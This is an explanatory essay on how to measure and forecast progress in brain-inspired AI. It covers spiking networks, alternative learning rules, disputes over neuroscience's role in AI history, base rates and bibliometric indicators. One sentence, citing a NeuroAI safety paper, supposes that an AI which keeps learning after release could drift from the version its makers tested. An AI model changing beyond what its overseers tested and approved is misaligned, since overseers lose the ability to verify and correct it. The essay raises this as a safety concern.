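# How fast brain-inspired AI advances, and how to forecast it

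## What counts as brain-inspired, and what a rate of progress is

Brain-inspired AI is machine learning whose designers took a specific feature from findings about the brain. The feature may be how nerve cells signal to one another, how experience changes the connections between them, or the layout of a region of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Such methods belong to NeuroAI, the field that combines neuroscience and artificial intelligence. *NeuroAI*, an essay on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, states that the term has no single definition but describes two programmes under it. In the first, scientists use neural networks as models of the brain. In the second, engineers use insights from the brain to build better AI. Brain-inspired methods come from the second. Ordinary data analysis, such as a program that tracks animals' movements, usually belongs to neither.

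The standard of comparison is mainstream deep learning, which uses large networks of simple units, now mostly transformers, running on GPUs or similar chips. Engineers train these networks by backpropagation. A formula, the loss, measures how wrong the network's output is. The algorithm then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how much a small change in each connection strength, or weight, would change the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Brains probably do not learn this way. Among other objections, *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) points out that the error has to travel back through an exact mirror image of the forward weights, while synapses generally carry signals in only one direction.

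Forecasters follow the alternatives because a shift to one of them could change when advanced AI arrives and what kind of system it is. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a roadmap from a US National Science Foundation workshop, argue that none of the field's major architectures emerged from scaling up its predecessor, and ask whether the next one will be ready when transformers reach their limits. On that view, a forecast that only extends the curve of GPU computing power leaves out something that could bring the date forward or, if the limits come first, push it back. Energy is part of the case. They put the training of a frontier language model at around 50 gigawatt-hours, which a brain running on 20 watts would need nearly 300,000 years to use. (This is a little unfair to the model, since one training run serves millions of people.)

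In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) hope that copying the right properties of brains would produce a familiar, human-like intelligence that people already know how to deal with, but they warn that a naive copy would also have human weaknesses. A machine that kept learning after release, as animals do, could also gradually become different from the version its makers tested.

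### Four things to take from the brain

The first group of methods borrows the signal. A unit in an ordinary network passes on a number such as 0.73. A unit in a spiking neural network sends a pulse or nothing. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total U, its membrane potential. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write it as

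U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − θS[t−1]

Here X[t] is the input at time step t, W is the weight on it, and β is a number below 1 that makes the old total leak away. When the total U exceeds the threshold θ, the neuron spikes (S = 1) and loses θ from its total at the next step; otherwise S = 0. With β = 0.9, W = 0.5, θ = 1 and a steady input of 1, the successive totals are 0.5, 0.95, 1.36 (spike), 0.72 and 1.15 (spike). Neuromorphic hardware saves computation when neurons don't spike. Intel's Loihi 2 chip, for example, computes only when a spike arrives.

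The all-or-nothing output makes these networks hard to train. If the total is 0.72 and training raises W slightly, the total also rises slightly but stays below the threshold of 1, so the output is still zero. The slope of the output is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the threshold. *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) still treats this as a fundamental problem. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along the chain from output to weight, so a single zero removes the whole learning signal.

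The most common remedy is the surrogate gradient. The network keeps the hard threshold when it computes its output but uses the slope of a smooth curve to compute the gradient. Eshraghian and colleagues recommend a curve based on the arctangent, but write, "We have no idea why it works so well." This doesn't help units far below the threshold, where the smooth curve is also flat. The other method is conversion, in which engineers train an ordinary network and translate its activations into firing rates. This loses some accuracy and usually takes many time steps. Conversion also complicates measuring progress, because a converted network's score can rise when mainstream networks improve, without any advance in spiking methods.

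Other researchers keep ordinary units and change the learning rule. In a predictive coding network, each layer has an activity and receives a prediction of that activity from the layer before. The network's "energy" is half the sum of the squared mismatches between the two. Training pulls the output toward the correct answer, the units adjust to reduce the energy, and each weight then changes according to the mismatch at its own layer. Equilibrium propagation is a related rule for any system that settles into a state of minimal energy. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) describes its two phases. The system first settles freely, then settles again while being nudged slightly toward the correct answer, and the small difference between the two states encodes the error. The rule uses only local interactions, so it needs no separate backward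 pass. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a doctoral thesis, identifies the main challenge as getting such rules to work in networks of more than ten layers on large datasets such as ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, then combined the two ideas to train a ten-layer network on the full-size images.

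The third thing AI can borrow from the brain is architecture. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a small puzzle-solving network with a fast module that works out details and a slow module that updates once every several steps, modelled on cortical regions that operate on different timescales. The likeness is loose, and the paper describes the modules in a footnote as conceptual abstractions that do not map onto specific brain rhythms. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) follows the brain more literally, basing Monty's repeated "learning module" on the cortical column, a small vertical unit of cortex that is a complete learner in itself according to the theory behind Monty. Memory replay also counts as borrowed architecture. During sleep, the hippocampus, which learns fast, reactivates recent experience and so gradually passes it to the slower cortex. The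 engineering version mixes stored old examples into new training so that a network does not forget them.

The last group uses measurements of real brains, either recordings of activity or a wiring diagram, called a connectome. A project can use these lightly, by fine-tuning an existing AI model on brain recordings, or more heavily, by running the connectome itself as a network. By mid-September 2026, enthusiasts were using a new map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system to control video games. That system has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) traced the source code where possible and found that most of the demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

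Whole brain emulation is at the far end of the range. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation in this sense. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up.

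One system can belong to several groups. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is brain-inspired mainly in its architecture, but its designers also defend their shortcut for computing gradients as closer to what the cortex could do.

### Rate, gap and contribution

Someone who asks how fast brain-inspired AI is progressing may want any of three numbers. The rate is how much a method improves per year. The gap is how far it trails mainstream methods at a given time. The contribution is how much of its score comes from its brain-inspired part.

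Results for equilibrium propagation show that the rate of progress can look poor even when the gap to backpropagation is small. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the earlier results that Kerjan and colleagues collect fell from a top-5 error of 39.2% in 2022 to 30.0% in 2024, a drop of about an eighth per year. Top-5 error is the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses. Their own five-layer network, in 2026, had an error of 36.6%, so a chart of scores over time would show performance getting worse. But the same network trained with backpropagation had an error of 36.5%. The gap between the learning rules had almost vanished on this task, and the rest of the set-up held the score down.

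The gap also depends on what counts as the mainstream. On full-size ImageNet, the ten-layer network reached 13.23% error, close to the 12.20% of its twin trained with backpropagation. Measured in years, it is much further behind, since the older result it had to beat was AlexNet's 15.3%, from 2012. Parity is a harder test than a similar error rate, because it requires a brain-inspired method to match the mainstream on a stated task with equal resources. Kerjan and colleagues found that the nudged network works best with about as many rounds of settling as it has layers, and every round requires computation.

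Researchers measure a part's contribution by ablation, which means removing or replacing that part of a system and seeing how the score changes. Wang and colleagues reported that their model, with only 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, ahead of some far larger language models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) then replaced the model's two modules, one slow and one fast, with a single eight-layer fast one and got about the same performance, so the two-speed hierarchy seems to have contributed little to the score. The ablation did not test everything the model borrowed from the brain, because it left the looping in place, and Wang and colleagues count recurrent connections among their three principles from the brain.

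An invented example shows why a healthy rate says little about the gap. Suppose a brain-inspired method needs 100 units of computation to reach a fixed accuracy and the mainstream needs 10. The brain-inspired method halves its cost every year, while the mainstream cuts its own to a third. (This factor, by which better methods reduce the computation for a given result, is algorithmic efficiency.)

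| Year | Brain-inspired cost | Mainstream cost | Difference | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 3.3 | 46.7 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 1.1 | 23.9 | 22.5 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.37 | 12.1 | 33.8 | 3.2 |

The lag is how long ago the mainstream method had the same cost, assuming it always improved at this pace. After three years the brain-inspired method is eight times better, but it has gone from ten times as expensive as the mainstream method to 34 times. The difference in cost has shrunk from 90 units to 12, so an advocate could accurately chart this and make the brain-inspired method appear to be catching up. For a buyer with a fixed budget, the ratio matters more than the difference, and it shrinks only if the brain-inspired method improves by the larger factor each year. The starting ratio and the two rates then determine the time to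 parity.

### The relabelling problem

Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, took their design from studies of the visual cortex, and both Etter and The Transmitter list them among the successes of brain-inspired AI. Yet hardly anyone who uses convolution today would call it brain-inspired, and the "mainstream" twin in the experiment by Kerjan and colleagues is a convolutional network. Once a borrowed idea works, people treat it as ordinary deep learning and reserve the label "brain-inspired" for ideas that have not yet succeeded.

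The definition of "brain-inspired" can bias a count of successes in either direction. Counting only what people now call brain-inspired leaves out ideas that succeeded and lost the label, so success looks nearly impossible. Zador and colleagues instead count by origin, tracing perceptrons, convolution and even the attention mechanism of transformers to neuroscience, which makes mainstream AI itself a brain-inspired success. But a history of successful ideas omits the failures, and Etter mentions a long record of failed attempts to build neuroscience principles into artificial networks.

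Some of the disagreement over neuroscience's value to AI comes from this. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) records a workshop at which Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine argued that engineers no longer need neuroscientists' insight to build powerful models, only more data and processing power. He cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI tends to limit it in the long run. Patel's argument doesn't contradict the roadmap's history of where engineers' tools came from, because it is about what engineers need now.

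Fixing the list of methods in advance solves this problem. A researcher can list every method whose designers said in, for example, 2015 that they had borrowed from the brain, and then track all of them, regardless of what people call them later.

### Indicators, targets and base rates

Nobody can measure the progress of a whole field directly, so forecasters rely on indicators, which are measurable quantities that stand in for progress. Examples include the number of papers published per year, the best score on a benchmark, and the size of the largest connectome. An indicator can change for reasons unrelated to progress. For example, the number of papers on spiking networks may rise because funders have begun to favor the subject.

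A forecasting target is an event or value defined precisely enough that a forecast of it can later be scored. One example is that by December 31, 2029, a published paper reports a network that learned without backpropagation, has a top-5 error rate of at most 5% on full-size ImageNet, and used no more than twice the training computation of a backpropagation network with the same error rate. "Brain-inspired AI catches up" is too vague to be a target because people could disagree about whether it had happened. One common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64.

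Forecasters start with the base rate, which is how often similar events happened in the past. Suppose researchers proposed twenty brain-inspired methods in one decade, and one of them reached parity within ten years. The base rate is one in twenty, or 5%, and forecasters then adjust the estimate up or down based on evidence about a particular method. If the successful method is now considered ordinary deep learning and is no longer counted as brain-inspired, forecasters will find no successes among the remaining nineteen.

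## What neuroscience has contributed to AI so far

A base rate for brain-inspired methods has to come from the history of AI, which researchers disagree about. Some think most of the field's main ideas came from findings about the brain. Others think engineers developed those ideas largely on their own, and that neuroscience provided a loose analogy or confirmed them afterward.

### The case that neuroscience drove AI

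*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known defense of the first view. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Hassabis co-founded. They argue that an intelligent machine could have any of a vast number of designs, that probably very few of them work, and that the brain is the only one that certainly does. Studying the brain can suggest new algorithms, which they call inspiration. It can also support an existing algorithm, which they call validation. If the brain turns out to use the same algorithm, engineers have a reason to keep working on it even while its results disappoint.

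"Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence" (2017) traces the two main approaches in modern AI, neural networks and reinforcement learning, to neuroscience. Artificial neural networks began in the 1940s as models of nerve cells, and convolutional networks took their filtering and pooling from recordings of single cells in the visual cortex. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, came from research on how animals learn. The paper also lists several newer methods and says that AI researchers sometimes borrow from the brain without acknowledging it. Its list is longer than it would be under a stricter definition of neuroscience, because it includes psychology and the study of behavior.

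Five years later, 27 researchers, including the deep-learning pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, made a similar case in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022; final version in Nature Communications, 2023). They say neuroscience has been "an essential driver" of progress in AI and expect it to be one again. They argue that language and abstract thought are recent additions to a much older set of skills for moving through an unpredictable world, refined by evolution over more than 500 million years, and that a machine with the perceptual and motor skills of a mouse would therefore be most of the way to human-level intelligence. They propose an "embodied Turing test" to measure such skills. An artificial beaver, for example, passes if nobody can tell its dam-building from a real beaver's.

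The 2022 paper answers the common objection that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. It points out that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that modern planes have a different goal from birds. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land on a branch would do well to study how birds do it. This is a good reply, but it implies that brain-inspired methods will help where the goal is to match an animal, and gives much less reason to expect them to help where engineers only want speed and cargo capacity. The paper also appeals for funding for training, shared computing and basic research, which a simple history of success would help to justify.

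### Gershman's re-examination

In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman goes back to the original studies and concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but that ideas mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. He concentrates on convolutional networks and reinforcement learning, where people who credit neuroscience can point to the most specific examples of its influence.

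In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that "simple cells" in a cat's visual cortex each respond to light in one small part of the visual field, the cell's receptive field. Kunihiko Fukushima built on their work in 1980 with the neocognitron, the first convolutional network. He assumed that all the cells in a layer apply the same filter, each at a different position. But the cells Hubel and Wiesel recorded differed from one another. Some receptive fields had a narrow center and wide flanks, others were lopsided, and their sizes ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye and nine to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel found that receptive fields grow larger away from the center of gaze, which also contradicts Fukushima's assumption.

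The unbiological assumption that every position uses the same filter turned out to be very useful. A filter five pixels square fits into an image 28 pixels square at 576 positions. With a separate filter for each position, the network would have to learn 576 × 25 = 14,400 weights, but with one shared filter it learns only 25. Gershman grants that the visual system inspired these networks, so the dispute is about how much it supplied. There is a good case that the local filters and the stacking of layers came from the brain. Engineers contributed training by backpropagation and the weight sharing that made the networks practical. Fukushima could not tell from the recordings that identical filters were the right simplification, even if a defender could argue that every model simplifies the biology.

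Reinforcement learning has a similar history. Its central algorithm, temporal-difference learning, adjusts a prediction whenever a later prediction disagrees with it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the program's estimate of the reward from situation s onward, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts future reward, and α sets the size of each update. The term in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a bell always comes before food, so the bell has a value of 1, and then a light starts to come before the bell. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the light's value rises from 0 to 0.5, even though food has never directly followed it. Animals also learn this way, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. Hassabis and colleagues treat it as especially relevant to the algorithm's origin.

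Gershman compares two publications on conditioning, from 1981 and 1990, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed temporal-difference learning. Both drew on largely the same animal data, but only the second used the algorithm. He argues that if the data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, it should have appeared in 1981. In between, the two worked out what problem a learning machine has to solve, and Sutton published the algorithm in 1988. The evidence that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward came later, in the 1990s. Animal behavior still gave Sutton and Barto something to explain, so it probably helped them pose the problem, even if it didn't suggest the algorithm.

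Advocates sometimes blur this order of events. The 2022 paper states that insights into animal behavior and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning, citing among other works the 1997 dopamine paper, which appeared nine years too late to have done so. In their 2026 roadmap, Zador and colleagues list temporal-difference learning among the insights that AI took from neuroscience, though they acknowledge in the same passage that Sutton and Barto had formalized the signal independently.

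Gershman also argues more generally that no "innocent eye" can look at brain data and see the principles in it. An observer has to know what kind of structure to look for, and that knowledge has usually come from elsewhere. Neuroscientists took theories of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's information theory and models of memory from statistical mechanics. Defenders might answer that inspiration is always loose, but Gershman replies that the word may then mean almost nothing. His argument shows that data without theory are not enough, though data could still help someone who has a theory choose between designs.

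Gershman proposes a weaker role for neuroscience than inspiration, which he calls convergence. When engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track, at least for building human-like intelligence. This is close to what Hassabis and colleagues call validation, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Gershman adds that convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. Nearly all of modern AI uses backpropagation, for example, though brains probably don't. For a forecaster, convergence is a reason to raise the odds that an existing method will succeed, but not a reason to expect a stream of new methods.

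### How long vision took

Even the strongest case, convolution, took a long time to pay off.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Hubel and Wiesel's recordings, 1959 | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980 | 21 |
| Neocognitron, 1980 | LeCun's network trained by backpropagation, 1989 | 9 |
| LeCun's network, 1989 | Dominance in computer vision, from 2012 | 23 |
| Whole path | | 53 |

The 2022 paper suggests that the gap might have lasted decades because the two fields were separate and few people knew both. That could explain the first 21 years but not the last 23, when engineers already had a working network and were waiting for faster computers and larger datasets. More contact between neuroscientists and engineers might have shortened about 40% of the delay.

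The lag from a single success is weak evidence about the next one, and its length depends on the starting date. Counting from Hubel and Wiesel's fuller paper of 1962, which the 2022 paper cites, gives 50 years. But if a similar lag still holds, a brain-inspired method that dominates by the mid-2030s will come from findings that are already old, and somebody has probably published an early version of it. It would also be too early to call a finding from 2010 a failure because it hasn't influenced AI, since less time has passed than between the visual cortex recordings and the neocognitron.

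### Did the brain finding come first?

Hassabis and colleagues give several newer examples, and for most of these the original papers are easy to check.

With experience replay, a reinforcement learning program stores its experiences and learns from them again later. DeepMind used it in DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels. According to Schaeffer (2022), DQN's developers wrote in 2015 that their success depended critically on replay. Hassabis and colleagues state that theories of memory, particularly of replay in the hippocampus, directly inspired the method. A companion article, *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), describes how "place" cells in resting rats fire in the same sequence as during an earlier run through a maze.

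The dates don't fit the claim that experience replay came from brain theories. The memory theory cited for it is from 1995, and the earliest of the cited replay recordings is from 1996. Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, had already named experience replay and tested it as a way to speed up slow learning. Later work usually cites the journal version, Lin (1992), *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*. When Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they credited Lin and gave statistical reasons for using replay. It lets the program use each experience many times, and drawing memories at random breaks up the strong correlation between one video frame and the next. They didn't mention the brain. Two years later, Google Research's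 *From Pixels to Actions* called the same mechanism "neurobiologically inspired". Brain theories may well have encouraged a company with many neuroscientists to pick up Lin's idea, but they didn't produce it. Replay's big success came in 2013, 22 years after Lin's 1991 paper, so ideas from outside neuroscience can also take a long time to succeed.

There are several accounts of where dropout came from. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) switched off each hidden unit with a probability of one half every time the network saw a training example. A unit then can't rely on particular partners, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations. A layer of N units contains 2^N possible smaller networks, and dropout also averages over a huge number of them with little compute. On ImageNet it cut the error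 from 48.6% to 42.4%. Their reasons were statistical, and their one biological comparison was to a theory of why sex evolved, in which mixing genes prevents them from depending too closely on one another. *Is it conceivable that neurogenesis, neural Darwinism, and species evolution could all* (2023) quotes a later dropout paper that calls this theory a motivation for the method.

The 2012 paper compares dropout to sexual reproduction, but Hassabis and colleagues cite it for their statement that the randomness of firing neurons motivated the technique. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) also says this randomness directly inspired dropout, while The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* traces dropout to synapses that fail to transmit. Hinton may also have had noisy neurons in mind.

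Attention is the most important of these cases, because transformers are built around it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, wanted to fix a bottleneck. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers of fixed length, and did badly on long sentences. The new network kept a separate list h for each word of the source sentence, and for each word i that it wrote it computed a weighted average,

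c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

where the weights α_ij add up to 1 and express how relevant source word j is at that moment. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, for example, the network can also take "man" into account, and so arrive at "l'". For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.8 to 26.8.

Psychologists had studied attention for decades by then, and their work inspired some image-recognition networks that look at one part of a picture at a time, as Hassabis and colleagues note. The translation work had a different source. In an email reproduced in Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?*, Bahdanau recalls thinking of English exercises at middle school, in which pupils look back and forth between two texts. Bengio added the word "attention" in one of the last revisions. TheIDea therefore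 came from an observation about people rather than a finding about the brain. The Transmitter's essay adds that the mechanism doesn't match what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention, and that its central step, multiplying one set of activities by another, would be difficult for neurons to carry out.

Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method that helps a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one, is a better example of neuroscience's influence on AI. Imaging studies had found that learning enlarges some of the small spines on which synapses sit, that the enlargement lasts for months, and that erasing it makes the animal forget. The method imitates this by adding a penalty to the loss for each weight, proportional to F(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the weight's value after the old task and F is how much that task depended on it. The penalty discourages changes to important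 weights while letting the others change more freely. Hassabis and Kumaran worked on the method, so their account of its origin deserves some trust. However, the method has been far less successful than convolution, and the 2026 roadmap still lists continual learning as one of AI's main unsolved problems.

| Method | Finding that advocates cite | Method appeared | Did the finding come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
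| Convolution | Visual cortex recordings, 1959 | 1980 | Yes |
| Temporal-difference learning | Animal conditioning; dopamine, 1997 | 1988 | Conditioning yes, dopamine no |
| Experience replay | Memory theory, 1995; hippocampal replay, 1996 | 1991 | No |
| Dropout | Random firing of neurons | 2012 | Yes, but the inventors drew a different analogy |
| Attention in translation | Visual attention, 1980s | 2014 | Yes, but the inventor recalls a school exercise |
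| Elastic weight consolidation | Synapse studies, 2005 to 2015 | 2017 | Yes |

### What base rate these cases support

On a strict reading, two of the six methods count, convolution and elastic weight consolidation, because each came after a brain finding and has a documented link to it. On a generous reading, all six count. Advocates chose most of the six as their best examples, so they are not a random sample. Even if they were, the strict count of two out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 78%, at 95% confidence.

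The larger problem is that a list of successes leaves out the failures, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate what share of brain-inspired methods succeed. Nobody in this debate has counted the attempts, and two successes would be a 10% success rate out of 20 attempts but 1% out of 200.

A rougher estimate can be made from how often an idea from the brain has changed the whole field. In the 83 years from the first model neuron in 1943 to 2026, a strict count might include only two such ideas, the artificial neuron and convolution. Adding temporal-difference learning and attention, based on the roadmap's history, makes four. If such ideas arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one more in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10k/83), where k is the number so far. That gives 21% for two and 38% for four. Counting four ideas instead of two nearly doubles the estimate, and the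 assumption of a constant rate is disputed.

### Whether the contribution is shrinking

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to expect neuroscience's influence on AI to decline. He argues against building in human knowledge because, over 70 years, general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation have won out. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Early computer vision looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but modern networks have dropped these and keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Sutton helped develop temporal-difference learning, and his essay is less hostile to neuroscience than people often assume. Convolution is itself the standard example of an idea borrowed from the brain. He objects to building in the contents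 of minds, such as ready-made ideas about space or objects, and wants engineers to build in only the methods that can discover them. A learning rule from the brain would meet that standard if it kept improving with more computation.

In an online discussion of the 2022 preprint, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that insights from neuroscience had been steadily falling in relative importance, while scaling up simple systems had worked better than almost all skeptics expected. One commenter replied that the past trend is a poor guide because brain measurement could improve suddenly. With enough funding, the commenter said, the resolution of fMRI scans might rise a hundredfold in ten years, and data previously useless to AI could become part of a large model. Christiano agreed that much more detailed measurements might yield different and more useful insights, though he didn't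 expect them to come from fMRI. (These scans track blood flow, which changes far more slowly than neurons fire.) He still considered the current trend an important indicator. Another reply pointed to the seniority of the preprint's authors. Christiano answered that 27 people holding a view doesn't show that it is gaining ground, and that the authors themselves were trying to revive it.

The preprint concedes most of the trend. It says that exchange between the two fields is far less common than it used to be, and that what AI takes from neuroscience is often decades old. It attributes this to a shortage of people trained in both fields, which money could fix, while Christiano's side sees neuroscience as an old source of ideas that matters less as other methods improve. Christiano also meant importance relative to other sources of ideas. If neuroscience supplies one major idea per decade while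 the engineers' own output grows from one to nine, its share falls from 50% to 10% even though it contributes as much as before.

Events since then have mostly supported Christiano's view. In 2017 Hassabis and colleagues expected ideas from neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable". The transformer appeared that year and displaced recurrent networks, whose internal loops are much closer to the brain's. The 2022 paper described language models as still struggling with causal reasoning and physical common sense. The 2026 roadmap concedes that frontier models are improving rapidly and are impressively robust within language, that scaling may well bring further gains, and that nearly all investment goes to transformers. Its case now rests on physical skill, learning after release, and efficient use of energy and data.

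The argument from better measurement is harder to judge. Neuroscientists now have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain and can record from tens of thousands of neurons at once. According to the roadmap, such data will let researchers extract specific algorithms for the first time. However, the brain findings in its opening list of AI's major leaps all date from the last century. The US intelligence agency IARPA funded the MICrONS project specifically to turn a map of mouse cortex into new AI algorithms, but the 2022 paper credits the project only with the dataset.

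## Counts of papers, citations and joint authorship

Histories of AI mostly record the ideas that worked. Databases of scientific papers also contain the ones that failed, and they cover every year, so they look like a better source of indicators. A forecaster can track how many papers on a subject appear each year, which fields they cite, and who writes them together, but it is harder to say what these counts measure.

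### From a database to an indicator

To count papers on a topic, a researcher chooses a database and searches it for papers that contain certain terms in the title, abstract or keywords. Web of Science and Scopus are curated indexes. The Microsoft Academic Graph, now closed, listed about 260 million publications, including conference papers, books and preprints. OpenAlex, a newer database, reuses its data.

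Searches on what sounds like the same subject can give very different totals. Tekin and Dener (2025), in *A bibliometric analysis of studies on artificial intelligence in neuroscience*, searched Web of Science for "neuroscience" together with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and found 1,208 papers from 1983 to mid-2024. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, searched the contents of 421 neuroscience journals for a list of AI terms. They found 26,374 papers up to 2019, about 22 times as many, even though they kept only papers with at least ten references and ten citations. A search like Tekin and Dener's can miss a paper about training a neural network to read brain scans if the paper never uses the word "neuroscience".

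Gaps in a database can also look like trends. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) shows a dip in AI papers in 2012 and attributes it to relevant conferences that did not take place that year. Fontaine and colleagues left out conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their work.

Citations and joint authorship show connections that a plain count of papers leaves out. In a citation network, an arrow runs from each paper to every paper it cites, and counting the arrows by field shows roughly where a field gets its ideas. In a co-author network, a line joins two people who have signed the same paper. Both are rough guides, since researchers may cite a paper because they used its ideas, as a courtesy, or to disagree with it. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *One Venue, Two Conferences*, found that American and Chinese institutions at NeurIPS, a leading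 machine-learning conference, cite each other's papers much less than those from their own region. A forecaster who judged a method by its American citations could therefore underrate it if the main work on it came from Chinese institutions.

### Counts that point the wrong way

Many studies of "AI and neuroscience" count papers in which AI is a tool for studying or treating the brain. Tekin and Dener's yearly total rose from 45 papers in 2017 to 176 in 2023, but the advances they highlight are in brain imaging, brain-computer interfaces, and the diagnosis and treatment of disease. A program that detects early Alzheimer's in a scan, for example, doesn't use ideas from the brain to improve AI.

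The Emerging Technology Observatory's country figures have the same problem. For 2019 to 2024, India ranks first with 3,993 articles on AI and neuroscience, ahead of the United States with 2,868 and China with 2,839. Among companies, the medical imaging firm United Imaging Healthcare leads with 52 articles, while DeepMind, whose researchers wrote the best-known defense of neuroscience's value to AI, has nine. These figures therefore don't measure how much companies learn from the brain.

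*Quantitative Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025), a conference poster, used the language model GPT-4o to sort about 50,000 papers into branches of neuroscience and adjusted the counts for the size of each branch and of the database. From 2015 to 2022, AI papers grew by 18% a year in neuroinformatics, 12% in computational neuroscience and 10% in neuroimaging, but levelled off in cognitive and behavioral neuroscience. These careful counts show which neuroscientists have found AI useful, but they don't measure how fast brain-inspired AI advances.

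AI's measured share of neuroscience papers also depends on the search terms. The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map* (2025) analyzed nearly 350,000 abstracts from leading journals and found that "deep learning" first appeared in 2014 and was in 1.5% of abstracts from 2024. Fontaine and colleagues used a longer list of terms and found that AI's share had reached 10% by 2019.

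### What AI papers cite

Citations from AI papers to research on brains and minds are a better guide to what AI takes from neuroscience. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) traces AI's citations back to 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, but researchers now mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Rahwan, a co-author, in *evolution of AI*, lists a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among the main trends.

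Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, give exact figures for natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language. They followed 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers. Computer science received 81.8% of them, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. In 1990 computer science had received only about 54%. To summarize the trend they use a diversity index,

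D = 1 − Σ p_f²

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. The index is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. If 80% go to computer science and 20% to one other field, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. For language research it fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, the lowest value on record.

The share of language researchers' citations that goes to psychology is 5 percentage points below the average across fields. But psychology's share of their citations outside computer science has been rising steeply. Wahle and colleagues think this is probably due to applications that deal with behavior, emotion and well-being. Researchers who build a chatbot to recognize sadness may well cite psychologists, even though its network needn't resemble a brain.

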